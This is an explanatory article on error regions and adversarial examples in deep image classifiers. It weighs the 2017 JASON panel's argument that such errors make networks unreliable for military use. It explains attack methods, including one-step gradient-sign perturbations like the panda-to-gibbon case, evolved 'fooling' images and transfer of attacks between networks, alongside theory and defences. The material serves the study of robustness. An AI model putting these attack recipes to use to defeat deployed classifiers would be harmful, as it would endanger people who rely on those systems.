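# Error regions in deep image classifiers and the reliability that safety-critical uses require

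## What is an error region, and why might it matter more to an army than to a photo app?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Since about 2012 the best classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are functions built from many layers of simple arithmetic. Their millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training on a large collection of labelled pictures. These networks sort holiday photographs, help doctors read scans and help cars detect pedestrians. They label most pictures correctly, but they sometimes give a wrong label, with a score close to 1, to a picture that any person would recognise.

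In January 2017 JASON, a scientific panel that advises the US government, told the Department of Defense that mistakes of this kind will always exist and that military systems probably cannot tolerate them. It made this argument in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. To evaluate the argument, we first need to define "accuracy", "confidence" and "mistake", because each has more than one meaning.

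### Images as points in a space

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and in the common 8-bit format each number takes one of 256 values. An image 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 pixels high is therefore a list of 3 million numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 3 million numbers fix a point in a space of 3 million dimensions. The input space is the set of all such points, one for every possible image of that size. For 8-bit images the set is finite, but the number of images in it has more than seven million digits, so nobody will ever check them one by one.

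Nearly all of these points look like television static. Recognisable pictures occupy thin slices of the space, which have far fewer dimensions than the whole. Within a slice, one picture can change gradually into another, as when a face turns from left to right.

A classifier labels every point in the input space, even those that are just static, and so divides the space into regions, one for each label. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) calls these by their usual name, decision regions, and defines the misclassification set for a class as all the points that the classifier gives a different label.

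### Confidence

The network computes a raw number for each possible label. The softmax formula then turns these numbers, z₁, …, z_K, into positive scores that add up to 1. The score for label k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j. Confidence is the largest of these scores. The formula does not guarantee that confidence equals the probability that the network is right, even though it looks like a probability.

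In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches its share of correct answers at every confidence level. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. They found that the networks of that time were not calibrated. On a standard set of small pictures, the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its share of correct answers, while that of a five-layer network of a 1998 design was close to it.

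Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident on familiar images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer networks on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and found that the newer ones' confidence scores tended to be too low. One of them, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of the test images correctly, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A simple rescaling of its scores cut the gap to 1.6 points. On heavily corrupted images, however, rescaling made calibration worse for another recent network, EVA.

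Calibration is a property of groups of images. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.99 to each of 100 images and gets 99 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those images, but it is still wrong about one of them with a confidence of 0.99.

### An average, and a claim about every input

Write h(x) for the label that the classifier gives to an image x, and c(x) for the correct label. The error region is the set of all x for which h(x) ≠ c(x). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, define the ordinary risk of a classifier as the chance that an image drawn from some stated source D lands in that region:

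Risk(h, c) = Pr over x from D of [h(x) ≠ c(x)].

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. It estimates one minus this risk, and it depends on the source of the images as much as on the classifier.

Clean accuracy measures how often sampled images fall outside the error region, but not where that region lies. A classifier with 99.9% clean accuracy might have an error region far from any photograph anyone will take, or one very close to every photograph of a panda. No number of correctly labelled test images can prove that the classifier is right for every possible input, though a single counterexample can disprove it.

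A classifier's low error rate on one set of images doesn't show that it will be reliable on images close to them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. It got 1.6% of them wrong. They then shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range between blank paper and full ink, making each one lighter or darker depending on which did more to mislead the classifier. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits easily.

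### Adversarial examples

Those altered digits are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that a test allows, and a norm is a way to measure the size of a change. Under the maximum norm, the size is the largest shift in any single pixel value. Under the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. The two can differ greatly when an input has many values. A shift of 0.01 in each of 3 million values has size 0.01 under the maximum norm and about 17 under the Euclidean norm, so a budget is meaningful only if its norm is specified.

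The problem is older than deep networks. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces it to 1988 work by the theorists Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when researchers found adversarial examples for simple spam filters. The term "adversarial examples" dates from 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks. NIST still describes defence against them as a well-known challenge.

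Theorists use three main definitions of an adversarial image, and they do not always agree. The first counts an altered image x′ as adversarial if the classifier gives it a different label from the original image x, h(x′) ≠ h(x). The second compares the new label with the correct label of the original, h(x′) ≠ c(x). The strictest requires x′ to be in the error region, meaning that the classifier mislabels the altered image itself, h(x′) ≠ c(x′). Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give a family of cases where the error-region definition disagrees with the other two. An example is the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any single digit changes the correct answer, so a perfect classifier changes its label too. It therefore fails on every input if robustness means keeping the same label,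 but never fails if robustness means staying correct.

For photographs, the definitions mostly agree. They coincide when the classifier was right about the original image and the change is too small to alter the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, assume that both conditions hold approximately when the classifier is accurate and the allowed change is small. Experimenters rely on this agreement because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, an altered image usually has no label of its own, so they cannot directly measure whether it falls in the error region. They use the original image's label instead, which is valid as long as a person would still give the altered image the same label.

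The definition of an error as h(x) ≠ c(x) breaks down for inputs that have no agreed label. Formal treatments, including that of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, assume that every point in the input space has exactly one true label, but static has none. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and for 98.35% of them the network gave some digit a score above 0.5, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They counted each of these as an error, reasoning that a sound classifier would have spread its score evenly across the digits. That standard is sensible, but it differs from h(x) ≠ c(x) because no digit would have been correct. They also trained another network to give no high scores to such noise, without losing accuracy on real digits. Because static makes up nearly all of the input space, statements about what a classifier does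 in "most of the space" largely concern inputs with no right answer, whereas what matters to anyone who means to use the classifier is how it handles inputs close to real pictures.

### The JASON argument

JASON was writing about basic research. The panel heard unclassified briefings in June and July 2016, mostly from academics, and learned nothing about particular defence programmes. It worried most about what engineers call the "ilities", which include reliability, maintainability, verifiability and attackability. In its summary of the study, the Federation of American Scientists singled out the difficulty of validating these systems as a major obstacle to military use.

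The panel's main illustration came from Goodfellow and colleagues. GoogLeNet, a leading network of 2014, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers multiplied a pattern that looks like coloured noise by 0.007, a weight that corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and added it to the photograph. The photograph looked the same to a human, but the network now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

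JASON described the pattern as the most direct route from the panda region to the gibbon region. The actual recipe was cruder. For each pixel value the researchers worked out whether a nudge up or a nudge down would worsen the network's answer, and then nudged every value by the same amount. They were not aiming at gibbons; that is simply where the picture ended up. (Why so blunt a method works is the subject of the next section.)

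From this example, and from the geometry of the input space, the panel built an argument that comes down to four premises:

1. In a space of millions of dimensions, some pockets will always be misclassified.
2. Such mistakes may be tolerable in some commercial systems but are likely intolerable in military ones, where the consequences are more acute.
3. Nobody can know the network's response to all possible inputs, so ordinary engineering assurance is hard.
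4. The network should therefore be one part of a larger system, in which other parts supervise it.

The sections that follow test these premises. None of them is as simple as it looks.

The panda example shows that one network had an error region next to one photograph. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced it, did not make the much stronger claim that every classifier must have such regions. It argued that deep networks can at least represent functions that resist small changes, whether or not training finds them. It also rejected the idea that error regions are small pockets. Moving an image steadily in a harmful direction produced wrong labels over broad, unbroken stretches, which would explain why adversarial examples are so easy to find.

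The contrast between commercial and military systems is really about the consequences of errors. A photo app that labels a panda as a gibbon causes a moment's irritation, but a driverless taxi is also a commercial product, and its mistakes can be far more serious. JASON partly acknowledged this. The panel wrote that meeting 80% of a need is sometimes enough for the commercial sector, while many defence applications need the other 20% as well, and that this need had also slowed the spread of AI into riskier parts of civilian life. For ground vehicles, it expected military standards to be tougher than civilian ones on performance but perhaps somewhat laxer on safety and trust. It did not give a tolerable error rate for either sector.

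Armies, unlike most photo apps, have enemies who may try to make a classifier fail. Accuracy on clean test images predicts performance fairly well when the images in use resemble the test images and nobody is choosing them to cause a failure. An opponent who repaints a vehicle to defeat a target recogniser is searching for the error region, so the region's location matters more than how rarely ordinary pictures fall into it. The panel includes "attackability" in its list of ilities, but it bases its case for intolerance of mistakes on their severity and says little about who might provoke them.

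Error regions make a system unacceptable only if inputs fall in them, by accident or by design, too often for the system's intended use. The panel partly addressed this in a later chapter, where it warned that training data may not represent the real world well enough and that some errors are much worse than others. It also asked for military requirements to cover error rates.

A network's response to any single image is easy to find by running the network. The panel's word "unknowable" applies to the response to all inputs, since nobody can read the whole pattern of responses off millions or billions of parameters. The values of those parameters depend on the training pictures and even on their order. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably disagree on rare inputs. JASON located the difficulty in these parameters and thought that normal software engineering could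 handle the surrounding code. The panel wavered on whether the difficulty is permanent. In its summary, it calls deep learning weak on the ilities "in its current state of development", but in the chapter behind the summary it suggests that the trouble may be intrinsic. Assurance doesn't require a complete list of responses if someone can prove a useful statement about a whole region of inputs at once.

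The panel was most tentative when it proposed a supervised system. It wrote that it "might be better" to treat networks as components, and pointed to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that combines networks with an explicit search through possible moves, but admitted that AlphaGo's designers had other reasons for that design. Supervision helps only if the supervising part does not fail on the same inputs as the network. A second network of the same kind is a doubtful choice because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, networks with different designs, trained on different pictures, often give the same altered image the same wrong label.

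## How does a classifier come to be confident and wrong?

Several mechanisms can produce a confident error, and researchers still disagree about which matters most. Sometimes the picture is unlike those in the training set, which a later section covers. It is harder to explain why a classifier labeled the panda picture "gibbon", because the picture had barely changed.

### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, kept a trained network's parameters fixed and adjusted the picture instead. They searched for the smallest change that would make the network give the picture a label of their choice. The search succeeded for every picture and every network they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of 2012, label a varied set of photographs as ostriches. Across 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065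 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 levels in an 8-bit image.

Random noise did far less harm than designed changes. When the team added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, half still got the right label. Designed changes about one-sixteenth as large left none correct.

The errors also carried over, in part, to a network trained on different pictures. The team split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. They then took changes designed for one network, enlarged them somewhat, and applied them to test digits. The other network got 43% of these digits wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Without the enlargement, it got only 5.9% wrong.

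Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the errors might sit in "pockets" so rare that no test set would contain one, yet so finely scattered that one lies close to every picture, just as there is a fraction close to every point on the number line. They admitted they did not understand how often such inputs occur.

### Small changes that add up

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the pocket explanation and proposed one based on how a linear classifier adds up small changes to its inputs. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker can change each of n inputs by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. If the weights have average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n. The total change therefore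 grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays tiny.

Many ImageNet networks take pictures 224 pixels on a side, which gives 150,528 inputs. Take 0.01 as the average size of a weight, a round number chosen for illustration, and 0.007 as the change to each input, as in the panda example. If every change is aligned with its weight, the score moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5.

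If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388, and the score moves by only

388 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 0.03.

The softmax formula turns this difference into confidence. The designed pattern raises one label's score by 10.5, which multiplies its odds against any other label by e^10.5, or about 36,000. A label that had trailed by 1,000 to 1 would now lead by 36 to 1, which is a confidence of 97% if there are only two labels. Noise of the same size fails because it raises the score by only 0.03, which shifts the odds by about 3%, a negligible change.

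Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network, though not a single sum, behaves enough like one to be fooled by a crude attack that treats the whole network as linear. Most networks use ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, and designers like them because nearly linear parts are easy to train. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, one step of this attack made a network mislabel 87% of the test pictures, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. Adding random noise to the training pictures gave almost no protection, as expected from the arithmetic.

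Depth can make matters worse. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of nearly 800,000 for the eight layers together. This does not prove that any real change grows that much.

On the linear account, transfer also occurs because networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a deep network and a simple linear classifier chose the same wrong label for 84.6% of the altered digits that both got wrong. A much less linear classifier agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. They concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the transfer, but not all of it.

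Tanay and Griffin (2016) described this explanation as "currently generally accepted" in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, but argued against it. They proposed instead that the boundary between two labels tilts along directions in which real pictures hardly vary, until it runs close to those pictures.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation more directly. A ReLU network divides the input space into many regions and is exactly linear within each. If the linear explanation held literally, a picture and its altered copy would lie in the same region. In practice, the line between them crossed many regions, more than a line in a random direction did. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that attacks which take many small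 steps and recompute the direction at each succeed more often than the one-step attack, a result that would be odd if the slope were the same all the way.

These results rule out the literal version. A looser version may still hold, since a function can cross many regions while its slope changes only a little in each, and the one-step attack does succeed. The arithmetic of the sum is correct either way, but it does not explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns that look like static to a person.

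### Signals that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that some of those patterns are real evidence. It defines a feature as any function f that takes an image x and returns a number, such as how furry the image looks. In a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, which means its sign tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is fragile if that average drops below zero when an attacker changes each image in the worst way allowed. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network learns fragile features as readily as sturdy ones.

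To test this, the team built a training set in which only fragile features could help. They slightly altered each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set until a standard network misclassified it, for example labelling a dog "cat", and then relabelled the picture to match the network's answer. To a person, the pictures still looked like the originals, so the new labels looked wrong. The team then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

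| How the new labels were chosen | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, unaltered pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| By a fixed rule (every dog becomes a cat, and so on) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible shapes would call dogs cats and so fail on normal pictures. The trained network scored 43.7% on those pictures, while guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. It could have learned the right answers only from the faint pattern that the attack added to the training images.

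In the reverse experiment, the team built a set of pictures that kept mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attack. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was fairly resistant too. So the weakness comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

This explains transfer better than the linear account does. If the fragile features are present in real images, separate networks will find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for another network.

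The finding has limits, some of which the team pointed out. Even when the labels are random, a little information about visible features leaks through, and Gabriel Goh showed that a network can use it to gain a small amount of accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that use no fragile features. These examples do not transfer, and a network cannot learn anything useful from them. Fragile features are therefore only one cause of adversarial examples.

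Nobody has a good description of these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that they may be fine patterns spread across the whole image, which human eyes or minds miss. They may not be wholly invisible, since the same article reports an experiment in which people guessed the machine's label at well above chance for most of the adversarial images they saw. High accuracy on test pictures may rest on genuine evidence that an opponent can easily reverse, which is a concern for anyone who has to rely on a classifier.

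A newer proposal is that confident errors can arise from the way networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features share directions, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates the others that overlap with it. This interference stays small on normal pictures because few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many overlapping features a little, so that their small effects on a chosen target add up. The linear explanation involves the same kind of sum, but here it is over features inside the network.

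Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack more of them in, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attack reduced the packing. When features paired up in opposite directions, however, the networks were less vulnerable than their degree of packing would suggest.

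The evidence from real networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of packing in ResNet18, an ImageNet network, so they relied on indirect signs. In the network's last stage, images altered by a many-step attack activated about 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. That fits the proposal, but it does not show how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition, and Gorton and Lewis accept there may be other causes.

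### Confidence far from the data

These errors all lie close to real pictures, but networks can also be certain about images that look like nothing recognizable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images by a process modelled on evolution. They started from random images, and in each round they made random changes and kept the image that the network scored highest for each label. With a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced static-like images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

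AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence over its thousand labels was only 21.59%, although 45 labels reached 99% or more. When the team evolved regular patterns instead of separate pixels, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. People could not name the objects in these images, but once told the label they could often see what the network had responded to, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or orange against the blue of water for "starfish".

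Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a network which only has to tell classes apart can give each class far more of the input space than its real examples occupy. An image deep inside that region gets a high score even if it is far from any real example. They added a "fooling image" class and retrained the networks. AlexNet's median confidence in newly evolved images dropped to 11.7%, but 15 rounds of retraining made no difference for the digit network.

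*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such predictions are unavoidable for ReLU networks. Multiplying all the pixel values of any image x by a growing number α moves the image outward along a straight line. This line passes through the network's linear regions, of which there are finitely many. Each region is convex, so a line that leaves one can never enter it again. The line must therefore eventually enter a region and stay there.

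Within that last region, the score for each label k has the form α × s_k + a_k, where s_k is a slope and a_k a constant. The lead of the label with the largest slope therefore grows in proportion to α. Softmax confidence depends on this lead, so it tends to 1. If the two largest slopes are 0.5 and 0.4, then at α = 100 the lead is about 10, and with two labels the confidence is 99.995%. The proof assumes only that no two labels have identical slopes in the region, and it is hard to imagine a trained network where this fails. Rescaling the scores, which works for calibration on familiar images, only delays the effect to larger values of α.

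Real images cannot go that far out, because pixel values have a maximum, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for a digit network. They then cut every pixel value back to the permitted range, and all four of the ordinary networks they tested still gave at least 98.7% of the images more than 95% confidence. The experiment shows that the behaviour also occurs among valid images, although the theorem does not prove this.

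Training can suppress much of this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their scores evenly over all labels, both on noise images and on the worst nearby variations they could find. In the scaling test for CIFAR-10, the share of overconfident images fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, with no loss of accuracy on real pictures. But average confidence was still 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection, that showed objects outside the ten classes. The training therefore helps less with unfamiliar objects, which a camera in use is more likely to record than static.

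The theorem depends on the network's design, so a different design may avoid the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class, which dominates the others far from the training data, prevents arbitrarily high confidence there. Older networks built from radial basis functions, units that respond only near particular points, are designed to have low confidence far away. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one such network still mislabelled 55.4% of altered digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. They also found that such units generalise poorly, and their attempts to train deeper versions went badly.

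### How much of the input space does a network call "cat"?

The fooling images suggest that each label covers a huge region of image space, and adversarial examples suggest that this region comes close to every picture. Salvatore and colleagues tried to connect these two observations by measuring the region. For each label, they defined a "perceptual manifold" as the set of all valid images to which the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence.

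They could not list such a set, so they sampled it. Each sample began as random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly from the permitted range. They repeatedly changed the image in the direction that most increased the label's score, and clipped any value that left the range, until confidence passed the threshold. They collected up to a million samples per label and estimated the dimension of the resulting cloud of points in two ways.

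The participation ratio measures how evenly the cloud of points spreads across directions. If λ₁, …, λ_D are its variances along D perpendicular directions, the ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ². It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line and D if the variation is equal in every direction. The two-nearest-neighbour method works locally, comparing each point's distance to its closest neighbour with its distance to the second closest. In many dimensions these two distances tend to be almost equal, so their ratios give an estimate of the dimension.

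Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. For a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For the real photographs in a class, the participation ratio was about 10, and the neighbour method gave about 20.

Larger pictures gave the same result. On ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 80%, the set for a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs. The team also tested CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP gives a similarity score instead of a confidence, so they required a score of 0.6, about twice what real photographs get with a vague caption. The sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters both had participation ratios above 135,000, and all the samples looked like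 noise.

To explain why a high dimension would bring the set close to every picture, Salvatore and colleagues worked out a toy case. They replaced the set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional box, and asked how far a random point would be from it. The expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is whatever distance remains in the directions that the ellipsoid does span. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 510 for a 10-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In simulations the whole squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

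Real networks are more fragile than the ellipsoid, so the toy case gets the direction of the effect right but underestimates its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. The usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 lets each pixel value move by 8/255, which allows a total distance of at most 1.7.

The team then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most trained to resist attack, by their robust accuracy. This is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after a standard set of attacks within that budget. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, and those sets lay further from random noise. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, still far above 10. In a few of their classes with the lowest ratios, such as deer at 80, the samples began to look like the animal. Thirteen ImageNet networks showed a similar trend.

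Strictly speaking, each of these sets has all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network. A network's scores change continuously, so an image above the threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. People likewise still see a cat when someone adds faint noise to its photograph. The team instead measured how the samples spread out, and their human baseline is a collection of photographs, which is much narrower than the set of all images a person would accept as a cat.

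The sampling method also affects the result. Random noise is already spread almost evenly in every direction, so if a set lies close to most noise images, the search stops after a short step and the samples keep nearly all of that spread. A high participation ratio and a short distance from noise are then partly the same observation. The neighbour method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, and its estimates were still rising at a million samples, so they are only lower bounds. The team also left out networks that hide their gradients, because sampling them would have taken too much computation, and the search failed for two pairs of network and class.

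Still, the trend across networks suggests that fragile features are not the full explanation. Salvatore and colleagues argue that if they were, robust networks would just ignore those features, and there would be no reason for the entire set to shrink. But the trend does not show that a lower dimension causes robustness, since training against attacks could produce both. A network can also gain a good deal of robustness without coming close to the dimension of real photographs. One with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples looked like noise.

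Salvatore and colleagues treat this dimension as something that better training could lower. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review theorems under which adversarial examples are inevitable, but those theorems depend on the number of pixels, which training cannot lower.

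## Does high dimension make error regions unavoidable?

JASON's first premise was that a space of millions of dimensions will always contain misclassified pockets. This could mean only that every classifier makes some mistakes. It could mean that mistakes lie close to most ordinary images, as they did for the networks in the previous section. Or it could mean that no way of building or training a classifier could keep its mistakes away from ordinary images. People often treat these claims as one, but the evidence for them differs greatly.

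### Distances on a high-dimensional sphere

Most of the relevant theorems rest on concentration of measure, the tendency of most points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any set that is not extremely small.

The simplest example is a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d, which is 0.045 when d = 500. If we call any one direction "north", a random point's height above or below the equator is one of its coordinates, and it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.045. About 95% of the surface therefore lies within 0.09 of the equator's plane. On a three-dimensional sphere, the same band covers only 9% of the surface.

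Suppose that a classifier is wrong on a share μ of a sphere's surface. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) calculated how far these errors can be from a random point. By a theorem from 1977, the average distance is greatest when the errors all sit in one round cap, say at the north pole. On a globe, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches 11 degrees from the pole, and most places are far from the cap. In 500 dimensions, a 1% cap reaches 84 degrees from the pole, almost to the equator, because so little of the surface lies further north.

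The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about

−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left.

| Error rate μ | Greatest average distance, d = 500 | Greatest average distance, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.010 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.012 |

Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance.

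Gilmer and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task in 500 dimensions. The classifier had to decide whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it correctly classified all 20 million further points used to test it. They then searched along the surface of the inner sphere, where the correct label never changes, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

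These errors were closer than the formula requires, since it would allow an average distance of up to 0.23 at an error rate of one in 10 million. The team also trained 60 networks of three designs and measured them during training, while errors were still common enough to count. In these networks, the average distance was always close to the maximum the formula allows. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors in the fully trained network.

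The sphere theorem does not rule out a perfect classifier. It links how often a classifier errs to how near the errors are, so it does not apply to a classifier that makes none. Gilmer and colleagues trained a perfect classifier for this task, using a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. They confirmed from the network's parameters that, after training on 50 million points, the ellipsoid lay between the two spheres. When they trained the same design on only a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length and the network had adversarial examples.

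It is safe to assume that every classifier of photographs errs somewhere, since nobody has built one that never does. But no mathematical law requires every classifier to err.

### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Noisy copies of a single photograph nearly lie on a sphere, although photographs in general do not. When independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of n pixel values, almost all the copies lie about σ√n from the original. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this fact in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to connect mistakes on noisy pictures with adversarial examples, two weaknesses that different groups of researchers had been studying.

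Suppose that the decision boundary near a photograph is flat and that the classifier mislabels a fraction μ of copies with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The nearest error is then −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.1 puts the copies about 5.5 from the original. If the classifier mislabels 1% of them, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, about 24 times closer than the noisy copies.

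Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of the picture's noisy copies, then used an attack to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to the error it found was close to the formula's prediction. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.25, and the attack found one at 0.19. An attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

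They also applied a theorem that holds even if the boundary is not flat. For any classifier that mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median distances for the five networks they measured were close to this maximum. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so it does not prove that there is an error near the clean photograph.

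To keep errors far from noisy pictures, a developer would therefore have to eliminate almost all mistakes in noise, which is hard. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy pictures with σ = 0.15. It labeled 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test pictures. They found one exception to the general pattern, a digit network trained to resist attack. It withstood small designed changes better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise, because its boundary was far from flat.

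These results help explain why most pictures have an error nearby. A smooth boundary and a modest error rate on noisy pictures are enough, without the finely scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined.

A network can still look very stable when someone tests it with random changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this the paradox of apparent stability. They consider a flat boundary at distance ε from a picture, and random changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around it. The chance that such a change crosses the boundary is at most

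½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

As in the earlier sum over pixel values, most of a random change cancels out, so it moves the picture very little towards the boundary. If the ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, the chance that a random change from within the ball crosses the boundary is at most about one in 10 million for a CIFAR-10 picture, and less than one in 10³²⁸ for a picture with 150,528 pixel values.

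In their experiments, a small designed change fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 94.2% of ImageNet pictures. The team then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those pictures, some up to ten times as large as the designed one. For 97.5% of the pictures, none of the random changes altered the label.

The flat-boundary formula exaggerates the effect. It predicts practically no failures in 2,000 tries, yet 2.5% of the ImageNet pictures failed at least once, as did about 40% of the vulnerable pictures in the typical two-class CIFAR-10 task. Real boundaries are curved, and the attack may also have missed closer errors, in which case the random changes were more than ten times as large as the smallest change that causes an error.

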